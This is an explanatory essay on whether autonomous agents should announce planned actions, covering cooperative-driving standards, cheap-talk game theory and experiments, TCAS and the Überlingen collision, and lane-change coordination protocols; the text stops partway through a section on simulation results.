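# Should Autonomous Agents Announce Their Planned Actions to Each Other and to People?

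## What a declared plan is and when it can be believed

A declared plan is a statement of what an agent will do, made before it acts and in a form that another machine or a person can use. An agent here is any machine or program that chooses its actions without a person directing each one. Some cars can broadcast the path they plan to drive, drone operators file flights as blocks of space and time, and some AI assistants show the user a plan before they start work. Designers build in these announcements to keep agents out of each other's way and to let people oversee them.

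A driverless car is waiting at the end of a slip road to join a main road. A second driverless car is approaching in the near lane at 30 miles an hour, 120 metres short of the stretch where the lanes join. The waiting car can pull out ahead or let the other pass. The speed and distance come from a merge simulated in *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles* (Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, 2023). Whether the approaching car should announce what it will do depends on whether the announcement would improve coordination or oversight, how the announcement could be false, and how anyone could check that the car keeps to it.

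### Four classes of cooperation

The vocabulary for such messages comes from SAE International, a professional body of automotive engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), usually known as J3216, covers messages between machines that help an automated vehicle drive. The standard has four classes, A to D, and each involves more cooperation than the one before, according to *CDA cooperation classes* (2025), a glossary from the EU-funded project FAME.

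Class A is status-sharing, which means telling others one's present state, such as position and speed, but not what comes next. Connected Automated Driving's *Status-sharing cooperation* gives the example of a roadside device that alerts nearby vehicles to a pedestrian nearing a crossing. At the merge, a waiting car that receives only status information must allow for anything the approaching car could physically do. If the approaching car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, a cautious waiting car has to plan for the possibility that it might reach the merge in about 5.5 seconds.

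Class B, intent-sharing, means telling others one's planned actions without asking for anything in return. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the approaching car announced that for ten seconds it would stay in its lane and go at most 0.55 metres per second slower or 0.44 faster than its current speed. Within those limits, it needs at least 8.7 seconds to reach the merge. This gives the waiting car about three more seconds, which may be enough to pull out. In the simulation, the period in which the waiting car could safely go first was much longer when it received the plan.

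In Class C, agreement-seeking, an agent proposes a joint course of action that others may accept or refuse. The waiting car could ask the approaching car to slow down, the approaching car could offer to make room, or a roadside station could suggest the arrangement to both. *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, describes all three variants and notes that an agreement may take several exchanges.

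In class D, prescriptive cooperation, an authorised party tells an agent what to do, and the agent is expected to comply. For example, a roadside controller orders the approaching car to slow down and the waiting car to go. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge of this kind and a procedure for testing it. ETSI would require anyone sending such orders to have special permission from a public authority, and lists police, rescue services, winter road maintenance and urgent transport of critical goods as likely holders.

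The letters rank how closely the parties coordinate, not how far anyone should trust the messages. The step from A to B matters most for trust, because radar can check a reported speed at once, but no sensor can check a plan until it is due to be carried out. SAE adds that nothing in its document implies that automated driving needs this sort of cooperation to be safe.

### Predictions, plans, promises and permissions

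Anyone who watches the approaching car for a few seconds can predict that it will hold its speed, but that is only an estimate, and the car has broken no commitment if the estimate is wrong. A declared plan is the agent's own report of what its planning software has selected. A promise adds an obligation, so the passengers in the waiting car would have a grievance if the other car promised to hold its speed and then sped up. Permission comes from someone else and removes an obstacle, but a car with permission to take the gap might not take it.

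Engineering documents tend not to distinguish plans from predictions. ETSI defines a trajectory as a "planned path" and adds in a note that others should be able to recognise it as a predicted one. Wang and colleagues suggest taking the announced speed limits from the motion planner when a car drives itself, and from records of past driving when a human drives. The two messages would look identical to a receiver, but only the first reports a plan, since the second is a forecast about a driver who may not know that the car has sent it.

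### When a costless message deserves belief

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. A declared plan can be cheap talk if an agent can send a false one freely and without punishment. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such messages can still have value. People act on what they hear, so a misled listener chooses badly, and if the speaker's own result depends on that choice, the lie hurts the speaker too.

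They concede that ignoring every message is always consistent with rational play. If nobody listens, speakers have no reason to tell the truth, which in turn leaves nobody a reason to listen. But they find this outcome absurd among people who share a language, because listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. For machines, a message standard has to supply that ordinary meaning.

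Two cars meeting head-on in an unmarked car park lane are in a simple matching game. Each can keep to its own right or left. If both make the same choice, they pass and each scores 3. Otherwise they stop nose to nose and each scores 0. The first number in each cell is car A's score and the second is car B's.

| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps left** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

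If both cars choose at random, each averages 1.5 points. Now suppose car A announces that it will keep right. If B believes this, B keeps right too, A then does best by keeping right, and each gets 3 points. The announcement is therefore self-committing, meaning that the sender will want to carry it out if it is believed. It is also self-signalling, meaning that the sender wants it believed only if it intends to carry it out. If A had planned to keep left, it would have lost 3 points by announcing that it would keep right. Farrell and Rabin, who use the example of two colleagues choosing a restaurant, regard a message with both properties as highly credible.

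Their example of two partners in a joint enterprise lies at the other extreme. Each partner gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does, so "I will work hard" has neither property, and talk alone cannot get them both to work hard.

*Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (Robert Aumann, 1990) describes the difficult case in between. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between hunting a stag, which takes two people, and hunting rabbits, which one person can catch. Artemis's payoff is listed first.

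| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis announces "stag". If Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But if Artemis has already settled on rabbits, she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope competes for the rabbits, so she still benefits from announcing "stag". Calliope gets 0 instead of 7 if she believes it. Because Artemis would announce "stag" whichever she planned to hunt, the message is not self-signalling, and Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it.

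Calliope also needs to be quite sure that Artemis will hunt stag. If p is the probability that Artemis does, hunting stag gives Calliope 9p on average and hunting rabbits gives her 8p + 7(1 − p). Stag is the better choice only when p is above 7/8, or 87.5 per cent, so she should still hunt rabbits if a message leaves her 80 per cent sure.

Farrell and Rabin took Aumann's argument seriously but still suspected that talk would do "a good deal" to bring the hunters together. According to *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), Farrell had earlier found the argument compelling if players choose their move before their message, but thought the matter unclear if the message comes first. A machine that plans a path and then broadcasts it chooses its move first, which is the case where Farrell found Aumann's argument compelling.

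### What people did in the laboratory

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross tested announcements of this kind in *Communication in coordination games* (1992). Paid subjects played anonymously in changing pairs, each choosing between a risky and a safe action. In the version closest to the stag hunt, players earned 1,000 points each if both chose the risky action. A player who chose it alone earned nothing, and the safe action earned 800 points whatever the partner did. Some pairs played without communicating. In others, one player first made a non-binding statement of what they intended to choose, or both did so at the same time. Ellingsen and Östling (2010) report in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* that 0 per cent of pairs reached the best outcome without messages, 53 per cent with one-way messages and 91 per cent with two-way messages.

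The experimenters also tried a game with an added cooperative option. In that game, one-way messages made the best equilibrium more common, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

The 91 per cent figure comes from a game without the temptation Aumann described. A player who meant to play safe got 800 whatever the partner did, so had nothing to gain from deception. Clark and colleagues restored the temptation by changing two payoffs, so that the safe choice earned 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not. They ran both games with 160 subjects at the University of Manchester, both without communication and with two-way messages, over ten rounds with a new partner each time.

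| | Safe choice always earns 800 | Safe choice earns 900 or 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome, in silence | 2% | 5.5% |
| Best outcome, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Mismatched choices, in silence | 30% | 27% |
| Mismatched choices, with messages | 13.5% | 47% |
| Both announced the risky choice and both took it | 137 of 148 | 32 of 130 |

Subjects announced the risky choice about equally often in both games, but they were less likely to mean it in the second. Judging by the rates, messages raised average earnings from about 684 to 886 points a round in the first game and lowered them slightly in the second, from about 649 to 638. In the second game, announcements persuaded some people to take a risk that their partners then didn't take.

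Later experiments differ on how much announcements help. Ellingsen and Östling report a study by Gary Charness in which one-way messages brought 86 per cent of pairs to the best outcome. They also report that Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005), in *Communication and Efficiency in Coordination Game Experiments*, found 52 per cent with one-way messages and only 34 per cent with two-way ones. A significant minority of subjects in that experiment misrepresented their intentions, and in some sessions subjects settled into making false announcements and then playing safe. Dugar and Shahriar (2018), in *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, found that bare statements of intention did no better than silence. When subjects could write freely, most gave a reason for choosing the efficient action. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*,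 found that announcements helped even groups of nine, in games where one person's low effort could lower everyone's result.

Merging differs from the stag hunt because each car would rather go first. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, studied pairs who wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. One-way messages produced coordination 95 per cent of the time, but a single round of two-way messages did so only 55 per cent of the time. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. When players fear a shared risk, both need to send messages because each needs reassurance. When one player has to give way, a message from one of them settles who goes first, but messages from both may conflict. For example, two cars can both truthfully announce "I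 am taking the gap" without settling which will yield. Farrell and Rabin compare this kind of conflict to two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side, and accept that a rigid convention may then work better than talk.

All of this evidence comes from people, who seem to lie less than they would if they only maximised their payoffs. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) found that about 80 per cent of subjects told the truth about facts that only they knew. Software won't avoid lying unless its designers build it to, so predictions about machines should probably give more weight to incentives than to the average honesty of people.

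### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a short cryptographic code that shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. The sending device computes this code from the message and a secret number, its private key. Any receiver with the matching public key can check that the code fits the message, and the check fails if even one digit of the message has changed. A certificate from a trusted authority ties the public key to a particular device or type of device.

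A valid signature on an approaching car's plan shows that whoever controls the car's key issued exactly that statement. It does not show that the car will hold its declared speed, that its speedometer works, or that the key has not been stolen. An old message also passes the check if someone records and replays it, so the signed text needs to include the time.

Signatures encourage honesty only indirectly. If a sender breaks a signed plan, the plan is evidence that an insurer or regulator can trace to the sender, and a penalty that follows gives senders a reason not to lie. Artemis gains one point by deceiving Calliope, so a fine of more than one point is enough to deter the lie if the fine is certain to be imposed. If only one lie in ten is detected, the fine has to exceed ten points.

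### Four sources of falsehood

Suppose the approaching car announces that it will speed up through the merge. The waiting car stays put, but the other car passes at its old speed. The operator may have lied by setting the software to send false plans so that merging traffic would hold back. An impostor beside the road may have sent the message in the car's name. The software may have announced the wrong lane or speed by mistake. Or the car may have planned to speed up but been unable to because a lorry ahead braked.

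Human drivers signal by mistake or have their plans overtaken by events every day. ETSI puts both cases under one heading, which covers the learner who sets the wrong indicator and the driver who swerves around a pothole. The two cases need different remedies. Testing and better sensors reduce errors. Testing can't stop a lorry from braking, so a plan overtaken by events needs a prompt correction instead. Signatures shut out an impostor who has no valid key. The defences against lies are penalties or a situation in which lying brings no benefit.

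The Manchester data show how hard it is to tell from outside why someone departed from an announced plan. When the safe choice always earned 800, three quarters of the subjects who announced the risky choice and then played safe had just seen their partner announce "safe", which gave them a reason to change plans. With Aumann's temptation restored, only 26 per cent had seen that announcement. The others had either lied or stopped believing their partners, and we cannot tell which from their choices alone.

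The same limit applies to checking machines. Conformance means that an agent does what it declared, within a stated tolerance. Conformance monitoring checks this while the agent acts, and raises an alert when its behaviour falls outside the tolerance. At the merge, monitoring would detect the gap between the announced and actual speeds, whatever its cause, but only after the waiting car had acted on the announcement. The tolerance is also a compromise, because a tight one would raise an alert at every swerve around a pothole and a loose one could let a careful liar go undetected.

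## Airliners that agree which one climbs and which descends

Airliners have exchanged a very simple kind of declared plan since the early 1990s, using the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS II, the version that gives crews instructions, is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It works without help from the ground, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend.

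### How two aircraft pick opposite directions

An airliner's transponder is a radio that answers radar signals with the aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS sends its own signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft. Wise (2025) explains in *Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?* that it uses the time each reply takes to calculate the aircraft's distance, and a directional antenna to find its bearing. According to slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, TCAS has a range of 14 nautical miles and repeats the process every second. So far, the aircraft are only sharing their status.

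The software then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate how much time is left. Two aircraft that are six nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 30 seconds. When a possible collision is 20 to 48 seconds away, depending mostly on altitude, the crew hears "traffic, traffic", a warning to look out and get ready. If the time falls to 15 to 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend".

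The software chooses between a climb and a descent by estimating how far apart the aircraft would pass in each case. It assumes that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then changes the aircraft's vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. Suppose aircraft A and B are both flying level, with A 300 feet above B, 30 seconds before they pass. In that time A can climb or descend about 590 feet at the usual rate of 1,500 feet a minute. A climb would leave A about 890 feet above B, while a descent would take it through B's altitude and leave it only about 290 feet below, so the software chooses the climb.

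A's equipment then sends B's equipment a message over the transponder link that forbids B from passing above A. B's software can still choose how steeply to descend, but it can no longer choose to climb. A's equipment repeats the message every second until the danger has passed. The message is closer to an order than a request for agreement, because B's equipment cannot refuse it.

Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly before the other and sends its choice first, and the other then takes the opposite direction. Occasionally both choose to climb at the same moment, and each receives a message ruling out the climb it has just chosen. Each transponder has a unique 24-bit address, and under a fixed rule the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice.

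A false message would benefit neither aircraft, because the message is self-committing and self-signalling, as in the car park example. But the computers exchange the plan, and on most aircraft the pilots have to carry it out. The pilots have not yet decided to follow the plan when the computers send the message.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev TU154M was flying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed near the German town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders, radio recordings and radar.

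| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; the Tupolev's crew begin to descend |
| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's crew switch off the autopilot and begin to descend |
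| 21:34:59 | 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb advisory; the pilot in command replies that the controller "is guiding us down" |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
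| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The plan the two computers had exchanged would have worked. The Boeing had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so the Tupolev would have passed well above it even by staying level.

The controller contradicted the advisory unintentionally. He began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend seven seconds before the advisory was issued, and his transmission lasted almost eight seconds, so their equipment told them to climb just as he was finishing. If TCAS had sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up, the same instruction would have been harmless. He gave his second instruction about five seconds after the Boeing's crew began responding to their own advisory. His screen showed neither advisory, and the Boeing's crew told him about theirs only 16 seconds later. He also told the Tupolev's crew to look for traffic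 to their right, when the Boeing was on their left.

A plan that machines share only with each other can therefore fail because the person in charge does not know about it and orders something else. This accident had other causes too. The Tupolev's crew knew about the advisory, since the copilot read it out twice, but they gave more weight to the controller's instruction. The BFU found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested.

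### Which instruction prevails

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the rules of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, were ambiguous enough for national regulators and manufacturers to read them differently. The rules are now much clearer. OPSGROUP, which writes for flight crews and operators, says pilots must follow a resolution advisory unless something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall, prevents them. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew report that they are clear of the conflict.

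Despite the rule, crews have still obeyed a controller over their advisory, as the Tupolev's crew did. On 10 June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. Swiss investigators found that one crew first followed its advisory, then obeyed the controller, according to a news summary that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum.

Engineers also changed the software to cope with crews who fly against their advisories. Earlier versions could already reverse an advisory, but EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists flaws in that logic among the reasons for an update. The Flight Safety Foundation calls the problem a "vertical chase", which can arise when one aircraft manoeuvres against its advisory and the two stay at nearly the same height. Version 7.1 detects this pattern and can reverse both advisories. In a case like Überlingen,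 it could tell the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend, which the Tupolev's crew were already doing.

This is conformance monitoring with an automatic remedy, because the plan changes to fit the party that departed from it. But the remedy takes time. The Boeing's crew would have had to stop a steep descent and start climbing with only seconds left, and a reversal could have made things worse if the Tupolev's crew had changed their minds at the same moment.

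TCAS version 7.1 also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by doing the opposite of what it called for.

### How often pilots comply

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, has measured how pilots respond to these instructions. When TCAS issues an advisory, the aircraft's transponder can send a copy to radar on the ground. For *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) collected these copies over 12 months in the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They compared 1,176 advisories with how the aircraft moved afterwards, leaving out any that lasted less than 8 seconds because the pilot may not have had time to respond.

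In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski classed only 38 per cent of advisories as followed, and 58 per cent as either not followed or flown in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international pilots' and controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA, to their members, used the same research and put the opposite responses alone at 34 per cent.

Part of the shortfall comes from measuring too early. The standard pilot needs 5 seconds to react and another 3.1 seconds to get from level flight to a descent of 1,500 feet a minute. A pilot who does exactly what the designers expect therefore takes 8.1 seconds and narrowly misses the target in a test at 8 seconds. A pilot who has to turn a climb into a descent misses it by more. Results were much better at 12 seconds, though pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

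Michalski and Drozdowski later added a method that allows for reaction time and the limits on acceleration. Even with these allowances, they found that crews often failed to follow climb and descend advisories correctly, regardless of how long the advisories lasted. FlightGlobal reports that about half of pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, despite a margin that the analysts considered generous, and that opposite reactions reached 22 per cent. Opposite reactions matter most because a pilot who descends when told to climb may close the gap between the two aircraft, while one who climbs too slowly still widens it.

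These figures do not show how often crews break a plan that two aircraft have coordinated, because only one aircraft received an advisory in 84 per cent of the encounters. Both received one in 172. The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. It found that airline crews generally did better than cargo, military and business crews, and that aircraft passed further apart when pilots followed the advisory correctly.

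One response is to automate the manoeuvre. Airbus offers an autopilot function that helps crews follow advisories accurately, and some of its aircraft can carry out the manoeuvre without human input.

### Showing advisories to controllers

Copies of the advisories already reach the ground, and some control centres show them on controllers' screens. Others rely on the pilot to report an advisory by radio. Supporters of displaying advisories argue that a controller who can see one is much less likely to contradict it. Pilots are at their busiest when an advisory sounds, and their reports may come late, as at Überlingen, or not at all.

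Opponents reply that the display could be late too. The radar data in the Eurocontrol study updated every 4 seconds, and the messages had no time stamp. A display also shows what TCAS has advised, which may not be what the pilot is doing. Given the compliance figures, a controller who assumes that an aircraft is climbing because TCAS advised it to will sometimes be wrong, and might steer a third aircraft into its path. If the screen shows an advisory but the pilot has reported nothing, it may also be legally unclear whether the controller is still responsible for keeping the aircraft apart.

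The timings at Überlingen support both sides. No display could have prevented the first instruction, because the advisories did not yet exist when the controller began to speak. But the pilot flying the Tupolev pulled back on the control column at 21:35:02, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. The controller repeated his instruction a second later, and at 21:35:05 the pilot pushed the column forward again. A screen that refreshed every 4 seconds could have shown the advisories by 21:35:00, before the controller repeated his instruction. With a radar that took 12 seconds to complete a rotation, they might not have appeared until 21:35:08.

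A display therefore seems easiest to justify where the radar is fast and the controller's only permitted response is to stop giving instructions. Using the display to predict where the aircraft will go is much harder to justify.

### Checking the altitude a crew has selected

Controllers can get more useful advance notice in ordinary flight. When a controller clears an aircraft to a new altitude, the crew normally set that altitude on a panel that controls the autopilot. Many transponders automatically send the selected altitude to the ground. The controller's system can show it beside the aircraft's label and raise an alert if it differs from the altitude the controller has entered.

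Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to climb from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, but the crew mishear and select 11,000, where another aircraft is flying level. At 1,500 feet a minute, the climbing aircraft takes two minutes to reach 10,000 feet. Until then, radar altitude alone would not reveal the mistake, because a correct climb would look the same. The selected altitude reveals it almost at once, and the controller can correct it by radio. Sharing intent allows a check before the action here because the controller has a record of what the aircraft should do, as a drone operator's filed flight also provides.

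The selected altitude can still mislead. A crew flying by hand may not follow the setting, and the flight computer may level the aircraft off earlier to meet a restriction on its route. During an approach, crews often select the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. Crews can also select the right altitude but set the wrong air pressure on their altimeter, which puts the aircraft at the wrong height. So a mismatch is a reason to check with the crew, but an aircraft can level off at the wrong altitude even without one.

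### False aircraft and false alarms

All of these checks assume that the signals come from real aircraft. Wise reports that the designers of TCAS gave little thought to deliberate interference. TCAS messages also have no digital signatures. The system is therefore more exposed to impostors than to the other three sources of falsehood.

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, on two weaknesses in the system. One could let an attacker make false aircraft appear on cockpit displays and possibly trigger unnecessary resolution advisories. The other could disable resolution advisories on aircraft with older transponders. CISA knew of no attacks using either weakness and thought them unlikely outside a laboratory. Upgrading to a newer transponder or to ACAS X, the successor to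 TCAS, removes the second weakness, but CISA had no remedy for the first. In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that regulators require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS.

In March 2025, several crews approaching Washington National Airport received alerts about aircraft that did not exist. On 29 January, an airliner and an army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people. In a letter, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) reported ten false resolution advisories and three abandoned landings. They wrote that the FAA traced the alerts to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service had operated outside agreed radio limits and without notifying the FAA.

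Official accounts differ on who was involved. At a March hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *NTSB Preliminary Report* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz blamed tests by the Secret Service and the Navy on the same radio band as TCAS, and the acting head of the FAA confirmed his account. The Navy later told Wise that it was not involved. The Secret Service first denied testing any drone system, then said it was still reviewing how the alerts occurred. The FAA said it had found and corrected the source. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the Secret Service, opened an internal investigation.

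The false alerts caused no collision, but at least one crew ignored a resolution advisory, according to Giacomo Longo, one of the researchers who had reported the weaknesses to CISA. He told Wise that pilots who get false alerts could learn to disregard real ones.

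## Cars that broadcast the path they plan to drive

Two aircraft using TCAS exchange a single choice, up or down, in the last half-minute before a possible collision. Cars on a motorway drive close together all the time, so a useful announcement has to cover which lane a car will be in, how fast it will be going and when. Engineers have designed messages that carry a car's planned path for the next few seconds, along with a procedure for asking another car to change its path.

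### What the messages contain

The American standard is SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), usually called J3186. The European standard is still a draft, but ETSI's 2024 study sets out the main ideas.

Designers distinguish a car's planned path, which it currently intends to drive, from its desired path, which it would drive if a vehicle with the right of way were not using the space. A car that broadcasts only its planned path is sharing its intent. If it adds a desired path, it is asking for help, and the exchange becomes agreement-seeking. A car can also offer a third path, which it would be willing to drive to make room for someone else.

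Under the rules in ETSI's study, planned paths must not conflict. If two do, the car without the right of way has to change its plan, and the other car may also change its plan if the change is acceptable. If the conflict persists, every car involved falls back on a safe action, typically slowing down. Cars that broadcast their true plans can reach this point just because their makers chose different safety margins. For example, a car joining a motorway may accept a gap of less than a second when the car already on the motorway is set to keep a larger one.

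Two cars can have an equal right to the same gap when one wants to enter the middle lane from the left and the other from the right. ETSI gives the gap to whichever announces its path first. This resolves the conflict when both cars announce that they are taking the gap, but it also favors a car that announces before its plan is firm.

The simplest way to describe a path is a list of points with times. ETSI prefers to name the lane and then give the car's position along and across it. This makes lane changes explicit and reduces the effect of small errors in the sender's position or heading. J3186 also lets a car claim a box of road, defined by map position or by the one or two vehicles next to it.

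In ETSI's study, paths would reach about 30 seconds ahead, while recent simulations use 5 seconds. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers a kilometre in 30 seconds and 167 metres in 5.

The study also suggests attaching a "cooperation cost" between −1 and 1 to each path. The best path a car could have if everyone else made way gets −1, and a path that requires the most effort it would make for another car gets 1. If a car's planned path has a high cost and its desired path a low one, others can infer that it badly needs help, perhaps because its lane is about to end. But each manufacturer would calculate these costs in its own way, and no sensor can measure how much a manoeuvre matters to another car. A car in no difficulty could therefore exaggerate its need to get more help, without any penalty for doing so.

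### When a car sends its path

If every car sent its path at a fixed high rate, most messages would repeat the one before. To avoid this, the researchers behind the simulations described below designed a rule that makes a car send its plan sooner when the plan has changed enough. Ten times a second, the car compares its new plan with the last one it sent. If the two are more than 1.5 metres apart at any point, it sends the new plan. Otherwise it waits until a second has passed since its last message before sending again. Lanes are about 3.5 metres wide, so a newly planned lane change always triggers a message.

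The same researchers also tried a risk-based rule, under which a car sends its path more often when it is less than 3 seconds from drawing level with another vehicle in its own lane or the next one.

### How far the standards have got

SAE issued J3186 in March 2023, and that first edition is still current. ETSI has been working on its equivalent since at least 2019, when *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers in Connected and Automated Driving* (Correa, Alms et al.) described the service as in preparation. By January 2025 the specification had reached draft version 0.0.9. In June 2026, *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov et al.) reported that work on both standards was continuing and that many critical design choices remained open. For example, neither standard specifies how a car should choose which other car to ask.

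Cars may start broadcasting their planned paths sooner through ETSI's ordinary status message. The January 2025 version has an optional field for the sender's future path, which a car would fill in about once a second.

No production car is known to broadcast its planned path. ETSI calls status-sharing "day 1" functionality. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, a European industry group, lists intention-sharing under "the vision beyond day 2" in its roadmap. Evidence about the benefits therefore comes from simulations and test vehicles.

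### One lane change, step by step

The most detailed public design follows J3186 and comes from Miguel Hernández University in Elche, Spain, and Toyota's North American research arm. *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a state machine, a list of the states a program can be in and the events that move it from one to another. *When Cooperation Should End* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to cancel.

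Suppose car A is stuck behind a slow lorry in the right-hand lane. It wants to move into the middle lane, but car B is coming up in the space it needs. Both cars are already broadcasting their planned paths. Before asking for help, A checks three things:

- A lane change within the next 5 seconds would let it drive closer to the speed it wants.
- B's planned path blocks the change.
- The change would become possible if B slowed at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then held its new speed.

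A also checks that nobody would have to brake hard and that neither car is already cooperating with another vehicle. If all these conditions hold and no message gets lost, the lane change might go as follows.

| Time | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | Broadcasts its planned path at least once a second | Does the same |
| 0 s | Sends a request every 100 milliseconds | Receives the request and checks whether it can help |
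| 0.1 s | Receives the response | Accepts, and sends a response every 100 milliseconds |
| 0.2 s | Sends a confirmation every 100 milliseconds | Starts to slow down and reports that it is carrying out the manoeuvre |
| 1.2 s | Watches the gap | Holds its new speed, 2 metres per second below the old one |
| 4 s | Finds the gap large enough and changes lane | Still holds its speed |
| 4.1 s | Goes back to broadcasting its planned path | Sees that A has finished and does the same |

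By the fourth second, B's slowing has added 6.6 metres to the gap. Each message carries the identities of both cars, a number for the manoeuvre, the time of the request and the time A expects to finish. These details help cars avoid confusing two nearby lane changes.

B can refuse by broadcasting its next ordinary message within 100 milliseconds, which A treats as a no. If A receives nothing for a second, it carries on with its original plan. An agreed manoeuvre expires 3 seconds after A's planned finish time. Since A can plan only 5 seconds ahead, both cars are released from the agreement at most 8 seconds after the request.

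### Why agreed lane changes fail

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues counted every possible outcome of such an attempt in a 2024 simulation. The success rate fell from 62 per cent with 10 vehicles per kilometre in each lane to 27 per cent with 25.

Lost messages caused almost none of the failures, at most 0.08 per cent of attempts at any traffic density. In the heavier traffic, 25 per cent of attempts failed because the other car was busy with another manoeuvre. This figure includes many repeats, since a refused car could ask the same car again straight away. Another 48 per cent failed after both cars had agreed, usually because traffic changed and A could not move over before the deadline. Every car in the simulation was honest, so none of these failures came from a car lying about its plans.

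When such an agreement fails, B has slowed down for nothing, and neither car can help another in the meantime. To reduce this waste, A sends B a cancellation message if it no longer has a reason to change lanes. B then stops making room and confirms within 100 milliseconds. In simulations by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, cancellation halved the average time that cars spent on failed attempts. Cars started about 20 to 30 per cent more attempts in medium and heavy traffic, but successful ones rose by only 5 to 7 per cent at densities between 20 and 35. Many of the additional attempts were also cancelled.

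If B is going too fast to make room comfortably, A can instead ask the car behind B, which may be able to open a gap that A can use a few seconds later. When Molina-Masegosa and colleagues allowed this, 20 to 30 per cent of attempts involved the second car back, and the success rate stayed about the same. Hardly any involved the third, because a gap that far back rarely reaches A within 5 seconds. A can look for these later gaps only if it has a good idea of where several other cars will be, which is the main reason to share planned paths.

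### How much planned paths helped in simulation

*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) tested how much better vehicles coordinate when they receive each other's plans. The simulation used a 5-kilometre motorway with three lanes in each direction, where a vehicle that left at one end reappeared at the other. Four fifths of the vehicles were cars, with target speeds within 20 per cent of 120 kilometres an hour, and the rest were lorries, with target speeds within 20 per cent of 80.

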